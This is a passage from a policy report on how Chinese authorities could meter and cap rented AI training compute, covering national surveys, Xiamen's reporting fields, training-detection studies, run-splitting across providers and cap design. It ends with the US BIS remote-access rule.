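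This survey covered facilities rather than rentals, so it apparently included clusters that companies built for their own models. It could therefore fill part of the in-house gap by giving officials each cluster's owner and chip count. But it recorded facilities as they stood at midnight on 31 March 2025, and a developer could have started and finished a large training run between then and the next survey.

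The companies filled in the forms themselves. Shanghai made them responsible for accuracy and said it would trace errors, but a false answer could still go unnoticed without an independent check. Electricity use provides one. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections include computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts at the same rating, which is enough to power roughly 1,600 accelerators. If a site declared 200 accelerators but drew 2 megawatts, its operator would have to explain what else was running.

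### The 2026 monitoring notice

In January 2026 MIIT issued a notice to automate this kind of reporting. The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reports that automated monitoring is to cover all 31 provinces and "key compute companies" by the end of the year. They are to join in two batches through the China Computing Power Platform. MIIT also wants better checks on data quality.

CCTV's report doesn't name the key companies, list the indicators or give a reporting interval. The system's usefulness for metering would depend largely on these details. If the key companies included the eight large sellers identified earlier and they reported by customer, MIIT would already have much of the data it needs to meter rented compute. If they reported only installed capacity, MIIT would have a faster version of the survey.

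The provincial half of the target is complete. Ten provinces had connected by August 2025, according to Zhu's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (2025), and all 31 had by 13 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). Xinhua gives no such count for the key companies, which matter more for metering, so their progress is unclear.

Xinhua also reports that the platform has accumulated billions of monitoring records. If 300,000 servers each sent one reading an hour, they would produce 2.6 billion records in a year without identifying any customers, so the total alone is not evidence of close surveillance. The platform is also a marketplace, with more than 10,000 registered business users and over 2,000 computing products. It may have records of who bought something there, but a developer that signs directly with Alibaba does not need to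 use it.

### What Xiamen asks for

Xiamen's city platform shows how much more an automated system could collect. Its technical specification, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), sets out what computing centres must send:

- an ID for each accelerator, with its brand, model and rated speed;
- each business customer's name, Unified Social Credit Code and industry;
- the compute each customer rents that day, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips;
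- the utilisation of each customer's GPUs, GPU memory and network, hour by hour;
- each contract's value, dates, field of application and description, with files attached.

These fields would give officials three of the four facts a meter needs: the seller, the customer and the quantity. If a centre reports that a company rented 100 PFLOPS (10^17 FLOP per second) on each of 30 days, the company could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at full rated speed, about a fortieth of the European threshold. Because each entry includes the credit code, officials could add up the company's rentals from every centre that reports to the platform.

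Officials can also run some consistency checks on the data. A centre's customer rentals should add up to the compute it reports as sold, and its sold and unsold compute together should match the combined speed of its accelerators. To hide a customer, a centre would have to lower its sales figure or assign the rental to someone else. If it also left the accelerators out of its report, the platform's data would still balance, and officials would need electricity or purchase records to find the omission.

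The measurements have problems. The specification does not say which number format a chip's rated speed should be based on, and when the speed is given as a range, centres enter the highest value. The specification also uses "utilisation" in two senses. For a whole centre, it means the share of capacity rented out, so a fully rented centre would report 100 per cent even if every customer left its machines idle. The hourly figures for each customer seem to describe actual use, though perhaps only the share of time the chips are busy.

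The records still don't show whether rented compute is used to train models. The contract form has 13 codes for the field of application, including transport, medicine and agriculture, but none for model training. Steady hourly readings might be a sign of a training run, but the specification has no field for individual jobs. If a reseller rents the machines, its name appears in place of the developer's.

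It is unclear how many centres send all this data, and the platform is small. The Fujian provincial government (2026) gives Xiamen's total public computing capacity as 2,660 PFLOPS, about 0.1 per cent of the national AI total. A developer that rented all of Xiamen's capacity would need about 109 days to reach the European threshold at 40 per cent utilisation, if the machines could work together.

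The city may have wanted detailed records because it subsidises rentals. Xiamen's 2024 notice on AI compute provides up to 50 million yuan a year in subsidies, covering up to half of a company's eligible spending. Records of contracts and hourly use would help officials detect companies that claimed the subsidy for machines they never used. A city can therefore have a budgetary reason to collect most of the data needed to meter each customer's use.

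### Identifiers and interconnection nodes

MIIT's interconnection scheme is meant to help customers find compute across many providers. The ministry launched it in May 2025 with an action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025). In its explanation of the plan, MIIT says it wants to make compute as convenient to use as water or electricity.

Each computing resource receives an identifier that encodes its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. A customer describes what it needs, the platform finds matching identifiers, and the customer's job and data go to the chosen machines. In CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), a study of the scheme's design, the address can narrow from a city to a server or even a single chip.

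An identifier records that a resource exists and who owns it, but not who used it or for how long. CAICT's design also gives each job sent through the network a task ID, which the platform uses to schedule, monitor and track the job. This is the only part of the existing systems that tracks individual jobs, and it would probably miss most large training runs. A developer with a reserved cluster can start jobs on it directly, and CAICT describes training across several linked centres as still in short-distance trials.

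By December 2025 the national platform held about 1.02 million identifiers and had connected 136 providers with a combined 117 EFLOPS. CAICT counts more than 7,000 organisations with compute, so about 2 per cent had joined. MIIT's growth figures imply a national AI total of roughly 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, so the connected providers had a larger share of capacity, about 11 per cent if all of theirs was AI compute.

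Card-hours are also counted. 李 (2026), in the newspaper Securities Daily, cites public data showing that use of public AI computing services was 1.407 billion card-hours as of December 2025. If that covers one year, it equals about 160,000 accelerators running continuously. At the 10 yuan per card-hour assumed earlier, those hours would cost about 14 billion yuan, but the market for AI computing services was over 130 billion yuan in the same data. The count probably misses a large part of the market, unless the market figure includes a great deal besides rented accelerators.

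#### Who runs the nodes

In February 2026 a MIIT notice called for a network of nodes to run the scheme. According to a summary by the Hong Kong news agency ET Net (2026), regional nodes register identifiers, match jobs to machines and monitor data. Industry nodes do similar matching within one sector and connect to the regional nodes. Both kinds get their identifier codes from a single national node. CCTV reported in September that MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes.

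A node's operator must hold a relevant telecom licence, unless it is a public institution. This gives MIIT some control over operators, but the rule doesn't require every company that lists compute to prove that it has a B11 licence. MIIT could easily add that check by asking for a licence number when a seller registers a resource. It could then spot sellers that offer thousands of accelerators without a licence.

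#### What "public compute" leaves out

The scheme applies to "public compute", a term the action plan never defines. It most likely means compute that its owner offers to others. It doesn't seem to mean state-owned compute, because the plan expects leading computing companies to connect their own compute.

On that reading, the scheme leaves out the machines on which Alibaba trains Qwen, DeepSeek's own servers, and private clusters at state firms and universities. Rented clusters could be missing too. Once a developer has reserved 10,000 accelerators for a year, their owner has little reason to list them because none are available to rent. A matching service doesn't need to include a fully booked cluster, but that cluster may be the most important one in the country for a regulator to know about.

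#### Joining in Shanghai

In June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration published *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), a call for partners that invited local organisations to apply as suppliers of compute, as users, or as builders of the city's platforms. Suppliers that join must connect their resources, offer stable service and report data such as the type and amount of their compute. The call doesn't mention customers' names or card-hours.

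Joining is voluntary, but a supplier that joins commits to reporting, and the partnership normally lasts at least a year. In return, the city offers recommendations, introductions to customers and possibly funding.

These terms should appeal most to sellers with idle machines. A company whose best accelerators are sold out for two years gains little from introductions to customers, so voluntary participation could leave out the clusters a regulator most wants to see. In June 2026 seven ministries and agencies issued a plan to "guide" platform companies to connect their distributed compute, according to TMTPost (2026). The plan puts some pressure on the large firms but does not require them to report.

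### The information security system

Licensed data centres must also run an information security management system, which helps the authorities supervise online content. Two telecom industry standards, YD/T 2248 and YD/T 2406, apply to this system. YD/T 2406 sets out how to test the system and its interfaces, according to the catalogue entry *YD/T 2406-2017 English PDF*. It took effect in January 2017, years before the current demand for AI chips.

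It is unclear which fields a data centre sends to the provincial administration. They probably include the customer, machine room, rack and IP address, because officials would need at least these to trace an illegal website to the people behind it. None of these fields measures how much computing a server does. A server with eight accelerators has the same rack and IP address whether it spends the month training a model or sitting idle.

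The system could still help officials check other records. If it showed a customer occupying 50 racks in a building whose owner had declared no accelerators, officials would know which building to inspect and whom to ask. Traffic data would be less informative, because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data with one another and may send very little over the internet.

### Tax invoices as a further record

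Electronic tax invoices would add a record of payments. A Chinese value-added tax invoice gives the names and tax numbers of the seller and buyer, describes the item, and has columns for unit, quantity and price. A company's tax number is normally its Unified Social Credit Code, so officials could match invoices with cloud accounts fairly easily.

An invoice that listed the chip model and 720,000 card-hours would be almost as good as a meter reading. If it showed only "computing service" and 7.2 million yuan, the amount of compute would be much less certain, because at the rents quoted earlier that sum would pay for about 980,000 card-hours on Nvidia's H20 or 395,000 on the more powerful H200. The tax authorities could reduce this uncertainty by requiring sellers to state the model and the number of card-hours. Invoices would still miss in-house training, and a payment may not be made when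 the job runs.

### How far each record reaches

The table places each record on the scale from total capacity to individual jobs.

| Record | Main contents | Frequency | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| National surveys | Chips and capacity at each facility | Once per survey | Total capacity |
| MIIT's automated monitoring | Computing resource data from provinces and key companies | Unclear | Total capacity, as far as is known |
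| Resource identifiers | Owner, location, type and specifications | Intended to be current | Capacity of participants |
| Shanghai's supplier reports | Type and amount of compute | Unclear | Capacity of participants |
| Xiamen's platform | Compute rented and hourly utilisation | Daily | Use per customer |
| Task IDs in the interconnection design | Resources and progress of each job | While the job runs | Individual jobs, if they pass through the network |
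| Information security system | Probably customer, room, rack and IP address | Unclear | Identifies customers but doesn't measure use |
| Tax invoices | Buyer, seller, price and sometimes quantity | With each invoice | Spending per customer |

### Matching supply with demand, or control

The official explanation for these systems is that China has too much idle compute in some places and too little in others. Xinhua lists scattered facilities, unclear inventories and slow monitoring among the problems the systems should solve. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI data centres, found that operators use some centres much more heavily than others, and raised particular concern about those built by local governments and state-owned firms. Governments that have paid for underused centres have good reason to count them and look for customers.

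The design fits this explanation. When CAICT launched a public interconnection platform in July 2024, its selling point was that users could see how many GPUs each provider had and how many were in use, according to the financial news site cnfin (2024). That helps customers looking for machines to rent. If Beijing had mainly wanted to restrict large developers, it would more likely have started by collecting their names and details of their biggest clusters, and it is unlikely to have made joining voluntary.

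Some evidence supports the other reading. Under the action plan, officials are to use interconnection to modernise their supervision of the industry as well as to develop it. Supervision could mean only checking service quality and network security. But officials could later use the same identifiers, data links and staff to enforce a stricter rule, and Xiamen's specification shows that going from counting machines to counting each customer's use is a fairly small technical step.

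Matching buyers with sellers explains the current systems better than control does. To use them for control, Beijing would first have to make reporting compulsory for every seller above a certain size, including those with no spare capacity. It would then have to require customer fields like Xiamen's nationwide, along with card-hours, the chip model and whether the rental is wholesale. Sellers already have most of this information in their billing systems, so agreeing on a national reporting rule may take longer than writing the software.

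Companies would need to report in-house clusters under the separate duty discussed earlier, and officials would need the right to inspect the machines. Otherwise a company could connect its ordinary servers to the platform and leave out its best accelerators.

Control would also require the authority to act on the data. A node could refuse to find machines for a new job, but a developer that already has a contract and a running cluster doesn't need the node. MIIT would need the power to order the seller, or a developer training on its own machines, to stop.

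## Recognising a large training job

A ministry with the power to stop a training run would still need to know which customer was running it. Cloud providers don't normally read their customers' code or data, but they can see how many accelerators a customer rents, how heavily they are used and how much electricity they draw. In small experiments, these signals have distinguished training from inference well. For the largest runs, the size of the order alone may be enough reason to ask questions.

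### What a provider can see

Providers already hold most of the useful information, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on six interviews with commercial providers. Billing records show which hardware a customer used and for how long, and they are hard for the customer to falsify. Many providers also track power use, network traffic and how busy each chip is, to keep the machines running well. Alibaba has published research based on such records, so the practice is not confined to American companies. Providers normally cannot access the customer's code, data or training settings.

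The table compares a large training job with inference. The storage and billing rows are inferences from how developers usually work.

| Signal | Large training job | Inference | Where they blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators reserved together | Thousands or more on one fast network | Smaller groups, each running a copy of the model | A popular service can occupy just as many chips |
| Duration | Weeks or months, then an end | Open-ended, growing and shrinking with demand | A one-year contract looks the same for both |
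| Chip use | High and steady | Rises and falls with users | Bulk jobs, such as generating data, run steadily |
| Network traffic | Heavy inside the cluster, little to the internet | A constant flow of requests and answers | Large models also need several machines for inference |
| Power | Rises and falls about once a second | Irregular | Bulk inference can be regular too |
| Storage | Repeated reading of data and saving of the model | Loads a finished model and mostly leaves it alone | Ordinary backups also recur |
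| Bill | One large reservation | Often by the hour or by the token | Reserved inference clusters produce the same bill |

In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls across the whole cluster together. An inference service handles requests that start and finish at different times, so the rises and falls in power partly cancel out. A cloud study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training left about 3 per cent of power capacity spare, compared with 21 per cent for inference.

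High chip use could be a good sign of a large training job in China. Fang Lei, who chairs the compute provider Jiuzhang Yunji (DataCanvas), told China Securities Journal (2026) that most customers, apart from developers of foundation models, can hardly get above 20 per cent GPU use in a single line of business. His company charges by the amount of calculation, so he has a commercial reason to stress how often rented chips sit idle. But if he is roughly right, a customer that keeps thousands of chips busy day and night is unusual.

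Storage activity is a less certain sign of a large training job. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a fault. A full checkpoint for a model with 500 billion parameters can take up several terabytes, and the provider could see repeated writes of that size. None of the classification studies described below used this signal.

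### How accurately software can classify a job

In 2024 the evidence was mostly indirect. Heim and colleagues cited software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT dataset. They warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that real customers' use would be more varied.

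In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 different workloads on Nvidia GPUs. Once a second, they read nine of the GPUs' built-in counters, which report things like chip use, memory, power and temperature. They then used the readings to train software to recognise which workloads were training a model.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, five seconds at a time. Training was easiest to recognise when the software updated the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have.

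Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of probe but gave the software no examples of training. The software learned to recognise the declared work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything else. This method would suit a provider whose customers have to declare what they are running.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole data centre would be enough to detect training. Their software looks for the once-a-second power cycle and follows it as it drifts. The meter must take at least two readings a second, which is modest, but they tested the method only on simulated data.

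| Study | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 and a small model | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% detected |
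| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated data centre | At least 96% detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because each study used different jobs and disguises. The methods might also work less well in China, because the studies used only Nvidia hardware, while Chinese providers also rent out Huawei Ascend processors and other domestic chips. Rahman and Tajdari found that software trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, but that training on eight GPU models raised the score to above 99 per cent on a ninth. A provider would therefore probably need recordings from its own Ascend machines, which it could make by running test jobs on them.

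The tests also used far fewer chips than a real cluster. Larger jobs may be easier for the regulator to detect, since Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of training that used several GPUs, even when they disguised it. Kimpson and colleagues expect the power cycle to become clearer as more chips work in step.

Who controls the counters also matters. A customer that rents only a virtual machine can't change what the provider reads from the hardware underneath. On a reserved cluster where the customer controls the operating system, the provider may depend on software that the customer could alter. An external power meter would avoid this problem.

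The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising a training run slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the simulated data centre, the most successful disguise required 93 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model, although the researchers measured that increase on a very small model. A developer that needed nearly twice the compute would have to rent more accelerators or keep them longer, and either would show up on the bill.

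### Reinforcement learning

Many developers now improve their models through reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, other software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generating answers is inference, so one job contains both training and inference.

*Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step of reinforcement learning into generation, scoring and training, and notes that developers typically use ordinary inference software for generation. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of such a job on a 32-billion-parameter model. Generation took 49 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent when answers were longer.

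A provider that checked those machines every few seconds would therefore see activity resembling inference about half the time. Software could still flag the job after recognising a few training phases, but a meter that counted only training phases would record less than half of the machine time.

Training and answer generation are harder to connect if the developer runs them on separate machines, especially at different providers. The generating cluster would then look like an ordinary inference service. However, the developer still has to send the updated model to the generating machines, after every training step in the set-up that *Jet-RL* describes. Regular transfers the size of a whole model would be a clue, because they would be unusual for a service that only answers users.

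A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by counting all of a customer's card-hours, whether they went to training or inference. The total would overstate the training done by a developer that also serves many users, but the developer could then provide records showing how much was inference. This leaves the work of separating the two to the developer, which knows how it used the cards.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP

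A run of 10^26 FLOP makes a useful example. It is not a Chinese threshold. California uses that figure in its law SB 53, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and it is ten times the European Union's. Suppose a developer wants to finish the run in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the rated speed it needs:

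**10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 32 EFLOPS**

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the developer needs roughly 32,500 of them, or 70 million card-hours. That many cards would be about 1.2 per cent of the official national capacity that Yicai reported, but a very large order for any single provider.

The H20 is much slower, at about 1.48 × 10^14 operations per second. The same run would take 217,000 H20s and about 470 million card-hours. SMM quotes rents of 6.60 to 8.16 yuan per card-hour in the Beijing region, so the run would cost 3.1 to 3.8 billion yuan. A developer is unlikely to find that many H20s on one network, so this estimate is a better guide to cost than to the size of a realistic cluster. IDC put total spending on rented infrastructure for training generative AI at 9.7 billion yuan in the first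 half of 2025. The market has grown since, but one such customer would still be hard to overlook in a provider's accounts.

DeepSeek's published figures imply a rate below the 40 per cent used above. The company reported 2.788 million accelerator-hours on Nvidia H800s for its V3 model, and Rahman puts that run at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The H800 has about the same rated speed as the H100, so DeepSeek achieved about 33 per cent of the 16-bit rating. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 times larger, would take about 85 million accelerator-hours, or 39,000 accelerators for 90 days. That is a fifth more than the estimate above.

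Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 with the rated speed used here. They may have assumed a slower version of the chip, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million H100 card-hours even at 100 per cent utilisation. That equals 13,000 accelerators running for 90 days, or 3,200 for a year. A rule based only on the number of accelerators could miss the slower run, so officials should add up card-hours over a year or more. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of use as well, because a customer might train part of a model at one provider and then move to the next.

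Most of this needs only the bill and the chip model. A closer estimate of how much computation was done would need readings from the machines. Power readings could be a substitute, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on hidden compute from them. But Kimpson and colleagues caution that total energy use only weakly limits the possible amount of hidden compute if the operator is trying to hide something.

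Jiuzhang Yunji already bills in a unit close to what a regulator would want. One unit is an hour of calculation at 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and customers pay for the units they use rather than the time they hold the machines. The example run would use about 89 million units.

### Splitting the run among five providers

If the developer divides its 32,500 accelerators evenly among five providers, each provider sees a customer with 6,500. Under a rule that requires a report on anyone with more than 10,000, none of the five would have to report the developer.

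| How the developer rents | Largest rental at one provider | Largest total under one company's code | Would officials see the full run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, one company | 32,500 | 32,500 | Yes |
| Five providers, one company | 6,500 | 32,500 | Only if they add up the providers' records |
| Five providers, five declared affiliates | 6,500 | 6,500 | Only if they add up the whole group |
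| Five providers, five undeclared affiliates | 6,500 | 6,500 | No |

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that such splitting is hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. In China, providers could all report to MIIT instead of showing their customer lists to competitors. MIIT could then use the Unified Social Credit Code to match the five accounts without examining any of the jobs.

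For this to work, providers would have to report customers whose rentals are well below the size that concerns the regulator. With the reporting line of 1,000 accelerators suggested earlier, providers would report all five rentals to MIIT, whose computer could add them up to 32,500 accelerators. The developer would need at least 33 providers to stay under the line with each one, and few providers can supply a large cluster.

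Adding up the accelerators rented by affiliated companies doesn't work if the companies hide their affiliation, much as it doesn't work with shell customers. Officials would see five apparently unrelated companies with 6,500 accelerators each. A low reporting threshold would still help, because companies of that size would be on a short list and officials could ask what each one does. They could also look for rentals that start and end together, payments from the same bank account, or data links between the sites. The links may be the best clue, since five parts of one training run have to communicate.

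### Training across several sites

Splitting a training run across cities is hard because the chips in ordinary training exchange results at every step, and links between cities are far slower than the network inside a cluster. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

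These methods are improving quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Rahman describes a later model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. The machines that trained it spent 94.5 per cent of their time calculating instead of waiting for data. Its developers compressed the data the machines exchanged by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality.

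But combining several copies usually gives a worse model than training one copy with the same compute. In Rahman's simulations, two small sites with slow internet connections lost about 20 per cent of their useful compute this way, and seven such sites lost about 40 per cent. At a 40 per cent loss, the example run would need about 54,000 accelerators, or 10,900 at each of the five providers, which is above the 10,000 line the developer was trying to stay under.

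The calculation is only a rough warning, because Rahman simulated sites with 16 accelerators each, and the loss should be smaller with larger models or good private lines. Rahman concludes that developers could still exceed several existing compute thresholds using small sites, though the cost would rise steeply for the largest runs.

The links are becoming cheaper in China. Fang says a 100-gigabit-per-second line between Jinan and Beijing could two years ago cost more than a million yuan a year, and now costs 200,000 to 300,000. He says a model developer can buy compute from both his company and others and use it together. Huawei claims its long-distance optical system keeps more than 98 per cent of computing efficiency.

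Jiuzhang Yunji and Huawei both have a commercial interest here, and neither company's claim proves that anyone has trained a frontier model this way. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, was more cautious in the same newspaper. He said that moving data over long distances wastes resources and that running different makes of chip as one cluster is especially difficult. CAICT describes training across linked centres as still in short-distance trials, which also suggests that the practice is at an early stage.

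For now, a developer would probably split a run because it couldn't find enough chips in one place. Splitting the run would still produce records, because telecom operators would know who rented the private lines between clusters. If MIIT combined those records with the compute reports, a fast line between two clusters with different customers would be worth investigating. Ordinary internet connections would leave a weaker trace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if methods for splitting runs keep improving, large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

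### False alarms and missed runs

Software that is right 98 per cent of the time can still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's software, which classifies work in 30-second windows, mistook other work for training in 3.06 per cent of cases. A day has 2,880 such windows, so at that rate a single inference machine would trigger about 88 false alarms a day if the provider treated every flagged window as an alarm.

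Waiting for repeated signs of training reduces the number of false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five successive windows, and it had one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency 1,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. When Kimpson and colleagues accumulated evidence over 24 hours, they had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

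Real data centres may have persistent sources of error that don't average out. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only process incoming prompts, and companies that run a model over a large batch of test questions. Both can produce a regular power cycle. So can the power controls on an Nvidia A100 when its load varies. A provider could learn to recognise some of these patterns, but a customer that knew which ones the provider recognised could imitate one.

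Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to the regulator. They suggested that providers first select customers by how much compute they rent, then ask them to declare its purpose, and use the software to check the answer. Errors would then do much less harm. If 30 customers in China had rented enough to reach 10^26 FLOP and the software wrongly flagged 3 per cent of them, officials would make about one unnecessary inquiry.

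Missed runs are harder to notice because they trigger no alert. A regulator could test the system by running a known training job. Kimpson tried this on two versions of the monitor, and the working one flagged all of the training while the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent. MIIT could do the same by renting a cluster through an ordinary company account and checking whether the provider reported the job. The test wouldn't find every fault. When a little training contaminated the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor still caught undisguised training but missed one disguised version entirely.

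Officials can also check the meter against the computing time that developers report when they publish a model. If a developer announced that a model had taken 2.788 million H800 hours and the national meter had recorded only 1 million, the rest must have come from the developer's own machines, another country or an unreported rental. Officials would find out too late to stop the run, but they would learn that the meter had a gap.

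### What a provider may do with the data

Chinese providers have to protect their customers' data. MIIT's guidance on how to do this, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引*, applies to the data centre business that requires a B11 licence and lists model training and compute scheduling among the services covered.

The guidance bars a provider from collecting, using or passing on customer data in any form without the customer's authorisation, unless other laws or regulations provide otherwise. Before giving the data to anyone else, the provider must explain the purpose, method and scope, and get consent. It must also protect customers' training datasets from leaks and contamination.

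Yet the same document requires providers of storage and computing services to track the use of their resources in real time, analyse it and detect abnormal use. Those that lease out servers should keep a register of each device's brand, model, main performance figures and source. These records would supply much of what a meter needs, including the chip model.

The guidance doesn't define "customer data", so it is unclear whether the restriction covers usage figures. The term most naturally means the files and information that customers store or process on the machines. If it also covered card-hours and power readings, providers would need permission to do the monitoring that the guidance requires. But this reading gives providers more freedom to collect the figures than to hand them over, and a cautious provider might refuse to send a named customer's records to a ministry without a clear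 legal order.

"Abnormal use" probably refers to faults, attacks or sudden overloads, so it wouldn't cover a large training job either. A customer that trains a model on a cluster it rented for that purpose is using it normally. MIIT would need to say that a training run above a certain size is reportable even when nothing is wrong with it.

Detailed records could also reveal trade secrets. A competitor who saw hourly chip use might learn when a developer started a large run, how often it failed and roughly when the model would be ready. MIIT could limit the risk by collecting only monthly card-hours for each large customer and leaving the detailed readings with the provider, which would keep them for a set period in case of an investigation.

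Officials might sometimes want to know more, such as which dataset a developer used. Heim and colleagues describe chips with a protected area that could let a customer prove certain facts about a job without showing the provider its code or data. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for that purpose. Metering wouldn't require it, because the customer's name, the chip model and the card-hours are all outside the customer's files. A rule explicitly requiring providers to report those details would fit the guidance's exception for other laws and regulations, and providers wouldn't have to touch the training data.

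## Writing and enforcing a cap

Requiring providers to report card-hours does not cap use. A cap also needs a rule that sets the limit, defines whose use counts towards it, and specifies what happens when it is reached. These choices affect one another. For example, officials can act before a run starts if the provider can check the limit against an order form, but they may have to wait for the developer's own records if the limit is in FLOP.

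### What to limit

The simplest cap limits how many accelerators a customer holds at once. The provider knows that number before delivery and can refuse the order, so nobody has to estimate utilisation or decide whether a job is training. But a developer limited to 10,000 H100s could still finish the earlier example run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. The same cap would also stop a company that wanted 15,000 accelerators only to answer its users' questions.

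A cap on card-hours per quarter accounts for both the number of chips and how long they are used. Providers already have the figures, but the rule would have to weight them by chip model. By rated speed, an hour on an H100 is worth almost seven on an H20, so an unweighted limit would favour whoever had the best Nvidia chips. That would conflict with the government's aim of getting developers to buy Chinese chips.

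A cap set by calendar quarter also lets a developer use two quarters' allowances in one continuous run. Suppose the limit is 20 million H100 card-hours per quarter. A developer with 18,500 H100s could use up one quarter's allowance in its last 45 days and the next quarter's in its first 45. That would put 40 million card-hours into one 90-day run, enough for about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Counting over a rolling period, such as the previous 90 days or the previous year, closes this gap.

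Total FLOP per run is the measure closest to what a safety rule is concerned with, and the European and Californian thresholds use it. But only the developer knows the figure precisely, and the rule has to define a run. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit, save the model and call the rest of the training a new run. If the rule adds up all the training behind a model, officials must decide how to treat a company that starts from a model someone else published.

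A workable cap would probably combine these units. The law could state the limit in FLOP, and officials could use weighted card-hours to decide whom to question. For the example run, they could question any customer who used more than 28 million H100 card-hours in the past year, the minimum such a run takes. The number of accelerators in an order would give early warning.

### Whom to count

A cap per account would be almost useless, because one enterprise can have several accounts. A cap per company would be easy to administer with the Unified Social Credit Code, but a corporate group could avoid it by renting through subsidiaries.

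Counting the whole group solves that problem but requires knowing who owns whom. It also puts unrelated businesses under one allowance, so a conglomerate's logistics arm and its model team would compete for the same card-hours. The rule might therefore need to exempt work that plainly has nothing to do with training. It would also need to define control, to settle whether minority stakes and joint ventures count as part of the group.

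American export rules already count this way. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, explains this requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

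Checking ownership still misses a contractor that trains a model for somebody else. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore lists questions for providers that include both who signs the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. A Chinese cap would need both questions, because a developer at its limit could otherwise pay an independent company to finish the training.

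### When to act

Approval before the job is the only option that prevents the run from starting. It fits the way Alibaba sells clusters, since customers fill in a form before they get the purchase link. The drawback is delay. If officials took 60 days, the maximum for a B11 licence application, a developer that had already reserved the 32,500 H100s for the example run would pay about 470 million yuan for idle machines, at the 10 yuan per card-hour assumed earlier. Developers would therefore have to apply before reserving anything, and officials would need a short deadline.

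Reporting during the job interferes less. A provider could alert MIIT when a group had used half of its allowance and again at 80 per cent. Officials would then have time to ask questions and could order a pause. Because developers save their models regularly, a pause would mean only idle time and perhaps some hours of repeated work. The saved copies would also make it easier for developers to continue elsewhere.

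A penalty after the run is the cheapest to administer and needs the least monitoring. It works for a company with a large business in China to lose. But by then the model exists, somebody may have copied it, and compliance with an order to delete it is hard to verify. The penalty would also have to be far larger than the fines for identity failures, which would be small compared with the rent for such a run.

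Requiring approval before the largest runs seems worth the delay because there would be few of them. Smaller jobs could go ahead with reports only.

### The American rule as a working model

The United States made most of these choices in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on access to American technology. The rule is the closest working model for a Chinese cap, although it operates through chip supply instead of cloud licences.

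National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sets out the main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted customers access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo.

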